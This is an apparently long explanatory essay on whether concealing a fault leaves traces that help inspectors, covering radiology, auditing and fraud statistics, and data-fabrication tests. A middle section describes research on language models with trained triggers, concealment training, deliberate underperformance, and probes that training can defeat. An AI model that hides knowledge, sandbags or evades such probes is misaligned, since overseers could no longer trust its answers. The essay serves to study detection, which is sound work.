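# Whether the act of concealment leaves traces that help inspectors

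## What would it take for concealment to help an inspector?

Inspectors such as auditors, customs officers, doctors and software testers examine a person, a record, an object or a program to find something wrong with it. Sometimes another person wants them to fail and hides the problem. Hiding it makes it harder to see, but the work of hiding can leave traces, such as a forged invoice or a story that has to stay the same each time someone asks. Whether concealment helps the inspector depends on which effect is larger.

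Experts miss a surprising number of faults even when nobody hides them. Radiology has unusually good figures on this, since a later diagnosis can establish what an earlier image contained. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* gives an error rate of 33% on films that contain an abnormality, measured against the consensus of a group of experts. The rate in ordinary clinical practice is about 4%, but that figure includes many normal films, and calling a normal film normal counts as a success. For an inspector, the relevant figure is the miss rate, the share of real targets that an inspection fails to find, which is closer to the 33%. Error rates in academic studies range from 13% to 90%, depending on the experiment and on what the researchers counted as an error.

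Breast screening looks somewhat better. *Why we still miss breast cancers* reports that readers misdiagnose 10–30% of cancers on screening mammograms. Chen, Dong and Gale (2014), in *Are abnormalities missed in the PERFORMS self-assessment scheme*, studied three rounds of a test in which roughly 700 readers at a time judged 120 deliberately difficult cases. The readers passed 16% of the malignant cases as normal or benign. They also wrongly flagged 15.55% of the normal cases, which is their false-alarm rate.

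Most of these misses are failures to notice. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* attributes 60–80% of radiologists' errors to perception: the abnormality was there to see, and the reader did not see it. When the reviewers behind *In-depth Retrospective Review of Originally Negative Screening Mammograms* went back to images from women who turned out to have cancer, they found clearly visible tumours in 19% of them, and two readers had passed each one. (The reviewers knew they were looking at hard cases, and the figure fell to 12% when they judged on the images alone.)

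If trained people overlook between a tenth and a third of faults that nobody is hiding, such as the tumours radiologists look for, they probably overlook a larger share of faults that someone is trying to hide. Auditors already assume that fraud is harder to find than honest error. The share overlooked would be smaller only if hiding a fault tends to reveal it.

### Passive defects and concealed targets

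A passive defect is a fault that nobody, including the system that has it, is trying to hide. A concealed target is a fault, object or fact that someone or something is actively keeping from the inspector. A trace of concealment is evidence that comes from the hiding rather than from the hidden thing.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) borrows a scale from the study of animal behaviour that helps clarify the word "actively". A stick insect misleads predators with its body and cannot stop doing so. An opossum plays dead in response to a threat, but by instinct. A poker player bluffs to make an opponent believe something, and would play differently if the opponent had different beliefs. The paper's machine example is a language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) trained to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice.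 Smith and colleagues think such a model is probably carrying out a trained response, without aiming to make Alice believe anything.

Suppose a trainer picked that trigger so that testers would never see the wrong answers. The fault is then a concealed target, because a person arranged for it to stay hidden. But there may be no effort inside the model to hide anything during testing, so a method that looks for signs of intent could correctly find none.

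### Where the evidence comes from

Inspectors have four possible sources of evidence when a car reaches a border with drugs in a compartment behind the dashboard. A dog may smell the drugs. Putting them there may have left fresh scratches around the screws. To keep them hidden, the driver needs an account of the trip, has to repeat it consistently, and can never let a garage take the dashboard apart. Finally, the workshop that built the compartment left weld marks, which would be there even if the compartment were empty.

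An inspector can catch the smuggler through any of these, but they support different conclusions. The dog would do at least as well with the drugs on the back seat, so its success is no evidence that hiding helps the inspector. The weld shows that someone equipped the car for hiding, though a better welder would leave less of a trace.

How the concealment was produced matters especially in research, because the experimenter usually creates it. In *Seamless Deception* (2026), for instance, classifiers were 98% accurate at spotting language models that had learned to conceal knowledge through further training, but did much worse when a written instruction produced the concealment. In the first case, the classifiers may well have been detecting effects of the training more than the concealment itself.

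The strongest claim about traces comes from Barton Whaley, who built a theory of deception from cases in war and stage magic, much of it with the political scientist J. Bowyer Bell. He held that hiding always gives an inspector something to work with. *Toward Practical Cyber Counter Deception* (Porter 2016) quotes the rule and credits it to both Whaley and the British intelligence scientist R. V. Jones: "Creating a deception simultaneously creates all the clues (incongruities) needed for its detection." Whaley added that there are always at least two incongruities, one in the thing hidden and one in the thing shown in its place. A warship disguised as a freighter still has to put its guns somewhere, and its dummy deckhouse differs from a real one. If Whaley is right, a deception succeeds because the inspector missed a clue that was there to find.

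Whaley's joint work with Bell is more guarded. Bell and Whaley (1982), in *Cheating and Deception*, write that hiding "almost never involves showing", and if nothing false is shown, only one of the two promised incongruities is present. (The National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) summarises a theory that Whaley also published in 1982, in which every deception has both parts, so the published versions do not quite agree.) Bell and Whaley's ideal hiding place for a penny is among other pennies, where only the person who put it there can tell it from the rest. They also mention the spy who takes an ordinary job and waits years for orders, and who until then is exactly what he appears to be. Stech and Elsässer (2004), in *Midway Revisited*, make a similar distinction in a diagram that shows some giveaways for active deception and none for pure denial. Heuer (1981), in *Strategic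 Deception and Counterdeception*, writes that the deceiver has a clear advantage.

There is also a selection problem, since historians can only study deceptions that somebody eventually uncovered. Even if the rule held without exception, it would show only that a clue exists. An inspector also needs to know how often people notice the clue and how often honest cases look just as odd.

### The condition

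Suppose the inspector has two checks. The ordinary check tests for the fault itself. It finds a share s₀ of passive defects and a share s₁ of concealed targets, and s₁ is smaller than s₀ if hiding works at all. The trace check tests for marks of hiding. It flags a share t of concealed targets and a share f of everything else.

This calculation assumes that the inspector follows up every alarm until any fault present is found. It also assumes that the two checks are statistically independent, so a target that escapes one is no more likely than any other target to escape the other. A concealed target then gets through only if both checks miss it, which happens with probability (1 − s₁)(1 − t). A passive defect gets through with probability (1 − s₀)(1 − f). The second formula includes f because the trace check sometimes raises a false alarm about concealment on an item that happens to contain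 a passive defect, and the inspector then finds the defect by luck.

Concealment helps the inspector, in the sense of making a target easier to find than a passive defect, only when

(1 − s₁)(1 − t) < (1 − s₀)(1 − f)

or, rearranged, when

t > 1 − (1 − s₀)(1 − f) / (1 − s₁).

Suppose the ordinary check finds 70% of passive defects, which is close to the radiologists' record on abnormal films, but only 20% of concealed targets. Suppose also that the trace check catches a fraction t of concealed targets and wrongly flags 5% of everything else. Passive defects then escape both checks at a rate of 0.3 × 0.95, or 0.285, while concealed targets escape at a rate of 0.8 × (1 − t). Concealed targets therefore escape less often than passive defects only if the trace check catches more than about 64% of them.

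How high the bar sits depends mostly on how well the hiding works against the ordinary check. With s₀ at 0.7 and f at 0.05:

| Share of concealed targets the ordinary check still finds (s₁) | Share the trace check must catch (t) |
|---|---|
| 0.7 (hiding achieves nothing) | more than 0.05 |
| 0.6 | more than 0.29 |
| 0.4 | more than 0.53 |
| 0.2 | more than 0.64 |
| 0 (hiding defeats the check completely) | more than 0.72 |

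When concealment barely weakens the ordinary check, almost any trace it leaves helps the inspector. Even when concealment defeats the ordinary check completely, the inspector still has a chance of detecting it if the check for traces is good.

Concealment is most likely to help where inspectors are bad at finding ordinary faults. If the ordinary check found 84% of passive defects, as the mammogram readers did, but still found only 20% of concealed targets, the share of hiders that a trace check must catch would rise from 0.64 to 0.81. If the ordinary check found only 30% of passive defects and 10% of concealed targets, a trace check that caught little more than a quarter of hiders would be enough.

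Both assumptions make the trace check look more useful than it is. Careless hiders probably tend to leave the fault partly visible and also leave many traces of hiding it, so the two checks often catch the same targets. In the extreme case, the trace check flags every concealed target that the ordinary check finds, and t has to exceed 0.72 in the worked example. Follow-up is also imperfect. If an inspector who investigates an alarm finds only 80% of the real faults, t has to exceed 0.8.

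The value of t can also change, because a hider who knows what the trace check measures can adapt to it. An inspector's most valuable tool is therefore an independent check, an observation that the concealer does not control or did not expect. (This is separate from the statistical independence in the formula.) Stech and Elsässer recount an example from 1942. American codebreakers suspected that Midway Island was the target of a coming Japanese operation, but the Japanese messages called the target only "AF". The garrison on Midway falsely reported, in an unencrypted radio message, that the island was short of water. Japanese listeners then informed Tokyo that AF was short of water, which confirmed that AF was Midway. The Japanese navy had kept the name of its target out of its messages but had not thought to guard against a false report.

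### When concealed targets are rare

A trace check can satisfy the condition and still be a poor reason to accuse anybody. If 100 of 10,000 items contain a concealed target, a check with t at 0.65, just above the required minimum, and f at 0.05 would flag 65 of those 100 items and 495 of the other 9,900. Only about 12% of the 560 alarms would be correct.

An alarm is still useful, because it raises the chance of concealment from 1 in 100 to better than 1 in 9. But the inspector has to investigate eight or nine alarms for every hider caught, and the condition assumed that each investigation would be thorough. People who rarely find anything may look less carefully. The mammogram review gives some reason to think so, since it lists the rarity of cancer in screening among the likely contributors to missed tumours.

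Computer security researchers have long known about this arithmetic. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) revisits a 2000 paper in which Stefan Axelsson argued that detecting network intruders takes a very low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. Erbacher reports that most machine-learning detectors still raise false alarms on around one event in a hundred, though a rare few reach one in a thousand. In the example above, a false-alarm rate of one in a hundred would make about 40% of alarms correct, and one in a thousand would make 87% correct. Lowering f improves this share far more than raising t could. If a trace check caught every hider but f stayed at 0.05, only about 17% of its alarms would be correct.

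To know f, the inspector needs a baseline for how honest or ordinary cases turn out on the test. Stech and Elsässer think intelligence analysts habitually fail to establish one, and they illustrate this with an invented case. Analysts detect krypton gas in a country, treat it as a by-product of uranium enrichment, and conclude that the country probably has a nuclear weapons programme. But engineers also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks, so in a country with many pipelines the gas is weak evidence of enrichment. A government that wanted to frighten its neighbours could also release krypton on purpose.

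### Clean cases are the wrong comparison

Much of the evidence on concealment comes from studies that compare people or systems hiding something with ones that have nothing to hide. These studies can show that hiding leaves a trace, but they cannot show that concealed targets are easier to find than passive defects, a claim that is easily confused with the first.

If the trace check in the worked example caught half of all hiders and the other numbers stayed the same, it would fire on hiders ten times as often as on clean cases. That would make a respectable published result. Yet concealed targets would escape both checks 40% of the time, compared with 28.5% for passive defects, so hiders would still be better off for having hidden. This would not be apparent from the study, which would not include measurements of s₀ or s₁.

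A second problem is that a supposed trace check may be reacting to the fault rather than to its concealment. A check that fires on anything unusual will separate concealed targets from clean cases, but it will also fire on passive defects. The rate f covers both clean cases and passive defects, so a study that includes only clean cases measures only part of it. If the true rate is 0.05 on clean cases but 0.4 on passive defects, the bar for t in the worked example rises from 0.64 to about 0.78.

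Testing whether concealment helps an inspector requires comparing concealed targets with passive defects of the same kind. One way is to keep the fault the same and vary the concealment. *AuditBench* (2026) does something close to this with test models, which are language models deliberately given a hidden behaviour so that auditors can practise on them. Some of these also went through concealment training, which teaches a model not to reveal the behaviour, and they admitted to it less often afterwards.

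Another way is to find two cases that look identical from outside. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) compared questions that a model answered wrongly despite knowing the answer with questions whose answer it had never known. The answers are wrong in both cases, so marking them cannot distinguish the two. Dingeto used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing text), to score how strongly the model recognises each option as correct. A large gap between the scores of the best-recognised option and the one the model gave counts as a sign of concealment.

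For a model trained to underperform on purpose, the gap was larger for a randomly chosen answer the model was hiding than for a randomly chosen one it didn't know 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A detector given only the text scored 52%. On two models that other researchers had built to withhold what they knew, the gap scored 89% and 85%. These are real differences between concealment and ignorance, though 72% is modest. The probe partly detects the model's knowledge, which is there whether or not the model hides it, so only the mismatch between that knowledge and the answer given is a trace of concealment.

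A simpler probe in the same study gave a misleading result. Its score of 0.985 suggested near-perfect lie detection, but the probe was detecting which option the model was about to output. The score fell to chance once Dingeto separated what the model recognised from what it output.

Dingeto adds that a model trained specifically to obscure its recognition can defeat the readout. In the condition, such training lowers t towards f. Once the two are equal, the trace check doesn't help, and a concealed target is easier to find than a passive defect only if the ordinary check finds it more often, which hiding is meant to prevent.

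## Are covered-up frauds easier to catch than honest errors?

Most studies of concealment don't compare concealed targets with passive defects. Accounting is a good place to make that comparison because auditors look for both covered-up frauds, which are concealed targets, and honest errors, which are passive defects. Either can put the same wrong number in the same account. ISA 240, the international auditing standard on fraud, distinguishes fraud from error only by whether the act behind the wrong figure was intentional.

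### One false invoice

Suppose a purchasing manager at a furniture factory steals $10,000 by billing the factory for oak boards that never arrived. The accounts department pays an invoice only when it matches a purchase order and a delivery note, so the manager forges all three. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), a national edition of the newest international text, gives a similar example of an employee embezzling payments for stock with false orders, shipping documents and invoices.

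A clerk then enters the invoice in the ledger, adding $10,000 of oak to the factory's stock and the same amount to its debts. The debt disappears when the factory pays, and the ledger balances at every step.

Other records are harder to reconcile with the fraud. The bank record shows which account received the money. If the manager used the name of a real timber merchant, the account number differs from the merchant's usual one, and the merchant's own books show no such sale. If the manager invented a merchant, the factory is now paying a firm with no history. At the year-end stock count, staff find $10,000 less oak than the ledger shows. To hide the shortfall, the manager has to create another false record that agrees with all the rest, whether by altering the count sheet, writing the boards off as damaged, or recording them as used in production, which makes that month's tables look oddly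 expensive to build.

Now suppose a clerk mistypes a genuine $1,000 invoice as $10,000 and the factory overpays. The invoice on file still shows $1,000, the merchant's next statement shows a $9,000 credit for the factory, and the ledger lists each board at ten times its usual price. Nobody has altered these records to match, so an auditor can find the mistake by comparing almost any two of them.

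The fraud contradicts fewer records than the error does, because the manager has forged the ones within reach. But the forgery gives the auditor two new ways to catch the fraud. The first is to find a flaw in a forged record. The standard's examples include serial numbers that repeat or run out of sequence, fonts that differ from the supplier's other documents, and electronic files edited after their supposed completion date. Invented amounts may also have unusual digits, which statistical tests try to detect. The second is to check a record the manager could not reach, such as the merchant's books. The auditor can do this independently by writing to the merchant directly.

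However, the standard requires auditors to investigate a document only once something makes it look doubtful, and they need not carry out procedures designed to find doubtful documents. In practice, they often start checking for traces of forgery only after the forger has made a visible mistake.

A more careful manager would also leave less to find. A bill for consulting work involves no stock, so no stock count can contradict it. If the manager brings in a real supplier and splits the money, the supplier's books will agree with the factory's, and the supplier will answer the auditor's letter with a false confirmation. According to the standard, collusion can make evidence seem "persuasive when it is, in fact, false."

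### What fraud investigators report

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for investigators, regularly surveys its members about people who defraud their own employers. Its report *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Each respondent described the largest such case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025.

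Almost all of these fraudsters covered their tracks. Only 11% of the cases involved no concealment. In 39% the fraudster created false physical documents, and in 33% the fraudster altered genuine ones. Creating false electronic files and altering real ones each featured in 28%. (The categories overlap, since one fraudster may do several of these things.)

Tips first exposed 43% of the frauds. Document examination first exposed 5%, and so did account reconciliation, which means comparing a balance in the books with another record such as a bank statement. This suggests that forged paperwork does not usually give fraudsters away, although the 5% figures probably understate how often it does, because internal audit (15%) and management review (13%) must also have turned up some suspicious documents.

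External auditors, the outside accountants who sign off a company's annual accounts, first detected 2% of the frauds. The share was also 2% in the United States and Canada, where 74% of the victim organisations had their financial statements externally audited, so a lack of audits explains little of the low rate. A better explanation is that these auditors look for misstatements large enough to matter to a reader of the accounts. The median loss in the survey was $104,000, which a large company can lose without anyone outside noticing. Only 2% of the survey's respondents were external auditors, so the data may also miss some of the frauds they caught.

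A tip can come from someone who noticed either the theft or the cover-up. A warehouse worker who sees a colleague loading company goods into a van has seen the theft, while a supplier who gets a query about an invoice it never sent has found a trace of the cover-up. ACFE counts both as tips, so we can't tell from its figures how often the concealment itself exposed the fraudster. But many of the tips came from people outside the fraudster's control. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%.

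The figures on accomplices fit the same pattern. Nearly half of the cases involved more than one perpetrator. The median loss was $55,000 when the fraudster worked alone and $324,000 when three or more people took part. Larger thefts may need more people, but ACFE thinks groups also get around controls more easily. Each accomplice is someone who might otherwise have noticed and reported the fraud, but who might also confess.

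The survey can't show whether covered-up fraud is easier or harder to find than honest error, because it contains no honest errors. Its breakdown of detection methods is a useful description of how the detected fraudsters were caught, but it doesn't separate the 11% who hid nothing from the 89% who hid something.

### Red flags need a baseline

ACFE also reports that 84% of fraudsters showed at least one behavioural red flag. This may be weaker evidence that guilty people give themselves away than it seems, because respondents chose from a list of 20 traits. The most common were living beyond one's means (39%), financial difficulties (29%) and an unusually close association with a vendor or customer (17%).

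But respondents answered only about perpetrators, so the survey provides no baseline for honest staff. Many honest people have money trouble or a difficult divorce, which are both on the list, and with 20 traits listed, an ordinary person has many chances to show at least one. If 9% of honest employees had each trait, and the traits were independent, about 85% of honest employees would show at least one, and the flags would not distinguish them from fraudsters. If 5% had each trait, the share would be 64%. Real traits tend to cluster in the same people, which would lower these totals, but the survey doesn't show by how much.

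The earlier arithmetic for rare targets applies here too. If one employee in 100 is committing fraud and half of honest employees show a flag, a flag raises the chance that an employee is a fraudster from 1% to only about 1.7%.

Hindsight probably inflates the 84% as well. The survey accepted a case only if the respondent was reasonably sure who did it, so respondents were describing people they already believed guilty. They may have reported things as warning signs that seemed ordinary at the time, such as a colleague's new car.

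Most of the traits on the list are not traces of concealment. Debt may explain why somebody steals, and expensive habits may show where the money went. The clearest candidate is an unwillingness to share duties, which 12% of the fraudsters showed. Somebody who keeps two sets of figures in agreement has a reason to keep colleagues away from both, but an honest employee may also be unwilling to share duties simply because they dislike delegating.

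### What auditors assume

The people who write auditing rules have long thought that concealment favours the fraudster. The Financial Reporting Council sets these rules in the UK, and its *ISA (UK) 240 (Revised June 2016) (Updated January 2020)* (2020) states that the risk of missing a material misstatement (one large or serious enough to matter to readers of the accounts) "is higher" for fraud than for error. It explains that fraud may involve carefully organised schemes to conceal it, such as forgery, unrecorded transactions and lies to the auditor.

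The current British text, FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 240 (Revised May 2021)* (2025), is more cautious and says the risk "may be higher". The older text gave concealment as the reason fraud in general is harder to find, while the newer one ties the extra risk to frauds that involved an elaborate scheme. The newer claim is probably better, because a fraud that nobody took much trouble to hide need not be harder to find than a mistake.

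The softer wording does not mean that British auditors have become better at finding fraud. The FRC also added a reminder that the difficulty of finding fraud does not diminish the auditor's duty to look for it. The new international standard, in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants edition, contains the same reminder but keeps the older wording that the risk "is higher". No version gives a number for the difference. All are based on professional judgement, and the profession has an interest in the matter, since an auditor who missed a fraud has reason to stress how hard frauds are to find. When the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the international standard, consulted on its revision, some respondents asked for more emphasis on factors beyond the auditor's control.

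The IAASB mostly took the opposite approach. Its *Basis for Conclusions* (2025), a staff account of the changes, explains that the board put the auditor's responsibilities near the front of the standard and separated them from the passage on the limits of an audit. The board also deleted a sentence that had allowed auditors to accept records and documents as genuine unless they had reason to believe otherwise. Accounting firms objected that readers might take the deletion as a new duty to authenticate documents. Regulators generally wanted the board to remove the same idea from another standard too. The British text still contains the sentence, although the FRC has added a duty to remain alert for signs of forgery next to it. The IAASB rejected a suggestion that auditors should adopt a "suspicious mindset".

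The revised standard also gives examples in which managers withhold cooperation, impose undue time pressure or obstruct access to records and suppliers, and the lead auditor judges this to be a possible sign of an attempt to conceal fraud. Auditors must also investigate when different people in a company give them inconsistent answers. IAASB's *The Auditor’s Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements*, a fact sheet on the revision, lists a new requirement to understand the client's whistleblower programme. That seems sensible, given that 43% of ACFE's detections came from tips. The revision applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so it is too early to know whether it helps.

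According to the standards, then, concealment leaves traces but is still likely to help the person hiding something. In terms of the earlier condition, this assumes that cover-ups reduce detection through the ordinary check by more than the trace check adds.

### Leaving things out

The oak invoice was an active deception involving false documents that an auditor could examine. A manager who wants to make a company look more profitable can often do so less conspicuously by leaving a real bill out of the accounts.

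In *Error or Fraud?*, Hamilton (2020) reports experiments run with a co-author on 58 corporate managers and 215 auditors. The experiments tested whether managers prefer to omit information or misstate it, and how auditors respond. The managers chose to omit a transaction from the financial statements rather than record it wrongly. When providing supporting documents, they also chose to leave out critical information rather than supply something misleading.

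The auditors then evaluated misstatements of each kind. They were less sceptical of omitted transactions than of misrecorded ones, and less sceptical of documents with missing information than of documents with false information. They generally assumed that omissions were innocent mistakes.

Hamilton's experiment showed auditors the misstatement, so its result concerns how they respond to a known omission, not how often omissions escape notice. An auditor who thinks an omission was an accident will correct the figure and move on, without finding whatever else the manager has hidden. The calculation in the previous section assumed that inspectors follow up every alarm, but they may not treat an omission as an alarm.

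Bell and Whaley's joint work allowed that a person can hide something without showing anything false in its place. A client who hides a supplier's bill, for example, leaves no forged document with mismatched fonts for an auditor to notice. The bill is still in the supplier's books, so an independent check can find it, but the auditor has to think of asking about a transaction missing from the client's records.

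Omission looks less common in ACFE's data than Hamilton's managers would suggest. Fraudsters deleted or omitted transactions in the accounting system in 12% of cases and created false physical documents in 39%. This must be partly because about 90% of the cases involved an employee stealing or misusing the employer's assets, and a thief who takes money through a false invoice has to produce the invoice. Only 6% involved false financial statements. But ACFE surveys fraud investigators, so if auditors tend to read omissions as mistakes, the data will also miss some frauds by omission because they never reach an investigator.

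### Sending the auditor elsewhere

A manager can also leave the misstatement in place and try to distract the auditor from it. Luippold (2009), in *Managing Audits to Manage Earnings*, tested two ways of doing this. Auditors received financial statements containing a deliberate misstatement that let the company meet its earnings target. Their task was analytical review, which means looking for figures that are inconsistent with one another or with the auditor's expectations.

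Luippold varied whether management told the auditors that the risk lay in certain other accounts, and whether those accounts contained planted errors that were easier to find than the real misstatement.

When management steered auditors towards error-free accounts, the auditors were unlikely to find the misstatement elsewhere. Luippold had suggested beforehand that auditors who check an allegedly risky area and find nothing wrong might conclude that the other accounts are accurate too.

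Planting errors had the opposite effect. Auditors identified the misstatement most accurately when management sent them to accounts that did contain errors. The planted errors were meant to use up the auditors' time, but they seem to have worked as a warning, a possibility Luippold had also raised in advance.

This experiment comes closer than anything else here to the right comparison, because it kept the misstatement the same and varied the effort to hide it. A remark about risk protected the misstatement, while the more elaborate tactic of planting errors exposed it. The difference was that planted errors put false entries in front of the auditor as traces of the concealment, whereas the remark left nothing in the accounts.

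This result may not carry over to real audits. The auditors were reviewing an invented client on paper, and a manager at a real company could learn from the result and stop planting errors. Hamilton found that managers prefer omission anyway, so the tactics that backfire may be the ones experienced fraudsters are least likely to use.

### The frauds nobody found

ACFE's survey included a case only if somebody had completed an investigation and was reasonably sure who the perpetrator was. It therefore leaves out successful cover-ups, as do Whaley's historical cases.

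Studying only the frauds that were caught can be very misleading. Suppose that there are 1,000 frauds, half with clumsy cover-ups and half with skilful ones, and that investigators catch 60% of the clumsy fraudsters and 5% of the skilful ones. Of the 325 cases they catch, 300 (92%) involve clumsy cover-ups. Anyone who studied only those cases would conclude that fraudsters nearly always leave obvious traces, when only half of the fraudsters in this example do.

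The same problem affects the finding that only 11% of known frauds involved no concealment. The share among all frauds is lower if unconcealed frauds are easier to catch, and higher if cover-ups tend to give people away. Telling which way the figure is off requires already knowing whether concealment helps or hurts inspectors, so the figure can't help answer that question.

To correct for this, researchers need to estimate how many frauds nobody catches. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, did so using the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. Andersen had audited Enron, the American energy company that fell apart in a fraud scandal in late 2001, and about a fifth of all large publicly traded American companies. After the scandal, its other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to check the old accounts carefully. Journalists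 and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) were also looking for similar frauds at these companies.

Dyck and colleagues counted only frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001, so the new scrutiny could have exposed these frauds but not deterred them. They compared how often such frauds were exposed at former Andersen clients and at other companies.

Let p be the share of companies committing fraud, assumed to be the same among former Andersen clients as among other companies. Let d be the chance of detection in normal times and D the chance under heavy scrutiny. Frauds then come to light at a rate of p × d among ordinary companies and p × D among former Andersen clients. Dividing the first rate by the second gives d/D. Since D cannot exceed 1, d equals this ratio if the scrutiny exposed every fraud and is lower if it missed any.

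The answer depended on what counted as fraud:

| Measure | Estimated share detected in normal times |
|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors exposed | 0.29 |
| Restated accounts, leaving out simple clerical errors | 0.34 |
| Securities fraud in general, from shareholder lawsuits | 0.47 |
| Accounting enforcement cases brought by the US Securities and Exchange Commission | 0.52 |

Dyck and colleagues' best estimate is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. They base it on the first two measures, for which the experiment has the most statistical power. On this estimate, at least two thirds of corporate frauds go undetected, and about 10% of large public companies are committing securities fraud in an average year. Most of this is alleged fraud, because the companies settled the lawsuits before any court ruled on intent, and a restatement need not involve fraud.

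The method's weakest point is its assumption that Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other auditors' clients. If they were, more frauds would have surfaced among them even without extra scrutiny, and the method would underestimate the normal detection rate. If fraud was 50% more common among Andersen's clients, for example, the estimate of 0.33 would rise to 0.5. Dyck and colleagues answer that earlier studies found no difference in restatements or audit quality between Andersen's clients and similar companies. They add that Andersen was convicted of obstruction of justice, not bad auditing, and that the conviction was unanimously overturned on appeal. This is reasonable support, but it relies partly on detected misconduct to argue that undetected misconduct was equally common.

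The result also gives Whaley's rule some support. If the estimate is right, heavy scrutiny exposed about three times as many frauds as ordinary scrutiny did. Most of those extra cover-ups must have left something that a determined inspector could find but that Andersen and everyone else had missed. It is not known whether the new inspectors found forged documents or only the false figures, so the result may be evidence about the inspectors' effort more than about traces left by concealment.

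If at most about a third of frauds come to light by any route, covered-up frauds are easier to catch than honest errors only if an even smaller share of comparable errors comes to light. That seems unlikely, because an honest error contradicts genuine records from the day somebody makes it, as the mistyped invoice did, and nobody is forging documents to make it fit. But this is a guess, and somebody could estimate the actual share. Dyck and colleagues excluded clerical errors when they counted restatements. The same comparison between former Andersen clients and other companies, run on those errors, would give a rough figure for how often honest mistakes come to light.

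## Do invented or altered numbers show up in statistical tests?

A single false amount on an invoice rarely looks suspicious, but someone who invents a year of expense claims, or the results of an experiment that never took place, has to make up hundreds of numbers. Large sets of genuine numbers have regular features that most people have never heard of, so an inspector may be able to recognise an invented set from the numbers alone.

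Wholly invented numbers are both the fault and a way of hiding it, since they are meant to make readers believe that somebody measured something. Altered data start from real measurements, and the editing can leave its own evidence.

### How people get numbers wrong

People expect chance to look more even than it does. *Using statistics to detect potential data fabrication (WCRI 2015)* (2015), a set of conference slides, gives the example of coin tosses, where people expect heads and tails to alternate more often than they do. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, a run of at least five heads or five tails occurs about 97% of the time, but somebody inventing the tosses may well avoid such a run because it looks contrived. Similar habits can affect the last digits of invented measurements, whereas in real measurements each last digit should usually be about equally common.

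A realistic spread is even harder to invent. *Contributions towards understanding and building sustainable science* (Hartgerink, 2020) discusses a suspect psychology study with three groups of 15 people. The reported standard deviations, which measure how widely the scores in each group were scattered, were 25.09, 24.58 and 25.65. In groups this small, chance typically makes the standard deviation vary by about 4.6 points, but the three reported values lie within about one point of each other. In simulations of honest sampling, only 1.2% of sets were this similar.

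Invented data may also lack the correlations found between real variables. The research blog Data Colada criticised a set of emotion ratings in which shame and embarrassment were negatively correlated (−0.27) and fear and anxiety were almost unrelated (−0.01). In real people, the feelings in each pair tend to occur together. Someone who fills in a spreadsheet one column at a time can make every column plausible but still get the correlations wrong, and ten columns contain 45 pairs to keep consistent.

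Fabricators often make the effect they want implausibly large. The Dutch psychologist Diederik Stapel, who confessed to inventing data, reported some effects that explained up to 95% of the variation in people's responses. Investigators treated such large effects as a sign of fabrication, although they began the statistical review of his work only after he confessed.

### Benford's law

Many people would guess that a list of payments contains about as many amounts beginning with 9 as with 1. According to Benford's law, the share of numbers whose first digit is d is often close to

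P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d).

This gives 30.1% for 1, 17.6% for 2, and only 4.6% for 9.

A company whose sales grow at a steady rate illustrates the reason. If its annual sales are $100,000, they must double before the first digit changes from 1 to 2. At $900,000, they need to grow by only 11% to reach $1 million, where the first digit is 1 again. The first digit is therefore 1 for much longer than it is 9, and the formula gives the share of time for each digit.

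Hartgerink explains that the law applies only to numbers that are measured from a true zero and range widely, from about 1 to at least a million. They must also have no upper or lower cut-off and no preference for particular digits, such as a preference for round prices. A large company's payments may come close to meeting these conditions, but adult heights in metres do not, because nearly all begin with 1.

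Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 payments and finds that 9% begin with 9, when Benford's law predicts 4.6%. If the law holds, the observed share has a standard deviation of √(0.046 × 0.954 / 1,000), or about 0.0066. The excess is about 6.7 standard deviations, which is too large to attribute to chance. With only 50 payments, the standard deviation is about 0.030, and the same share is only 1.5 standard deviations too high. A list of 50 genuine payments will often deviate that much for at least one of the nine digits.

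Ruling out chance does not establish fraud. The excess in the longer list is about 44 payments. Four offices that each pay a $95 phone bill every month would add 48 in a year. A manager who needs a second signature for bills of $10,000 or more could produce the same excess by splitting large bills into payments of $9,500. The auditor can easily tell the two cases apart by reading the payments, so the test is mainly useful for choosing which payments to read.

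A fabricator who knows about the test can choose amounts that pass it, and Hartgerink cites research suggesting that people may be able to produce suitable first digits. Someone who changes only a few genuine records also keeps most of the features of honest data without needing to understand them. Passing several tests at once is harder, especially if the inspector has not announced them, though data that matched honest data exactly would pass them all.

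### Asking researchers to invent data

Known frauds are poor evidence of how well these tests work, because they include only the frauds that were caught. In *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools*, Hartgerink, Voelkel, Wicherts and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by asking researchers to fabricate results.

In the first study, psychologists invented means and standard deviations for experiments on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. They knew their results would undergo statistical tests, and the three whose results were hardest to detect received a bonus. The study compared 39 invented sets of results with 36 presumably genuine sets from a large replication project. The second study used raw data from the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. It compared 28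 invented datasets with 21 presumably genuine ones.

| What the test looked for | Invented summary results | Invented raw data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations that were too similar | Fairly good | Fairly good to excellent |
| Effects that were too large | Fairly good | Fairly good to excellent |
| Groups that were too alike where no difference was expected | Poor | Not tested |
| Unusual links between variables | Not tested | Fairly good to excellent |
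| Unusual first or last digits | Not tested | No better than chance |

In terms of the earlier condition, t equals f for the digit tests, so they gave the inspector no help at all.

We can infer little about company payments from this result, because response times in a Stroop task cover too narrow a range for Benford's law. Three of the same researchers had left the law out of the combined test in *The value of statistical tools to detect data fabrication* (Hartgerink, Wicherts and van Assen, 2016) because they expected it to be of little use. But last-digit tests do not need a wide range, and they also performed poorly on the Stroop data.

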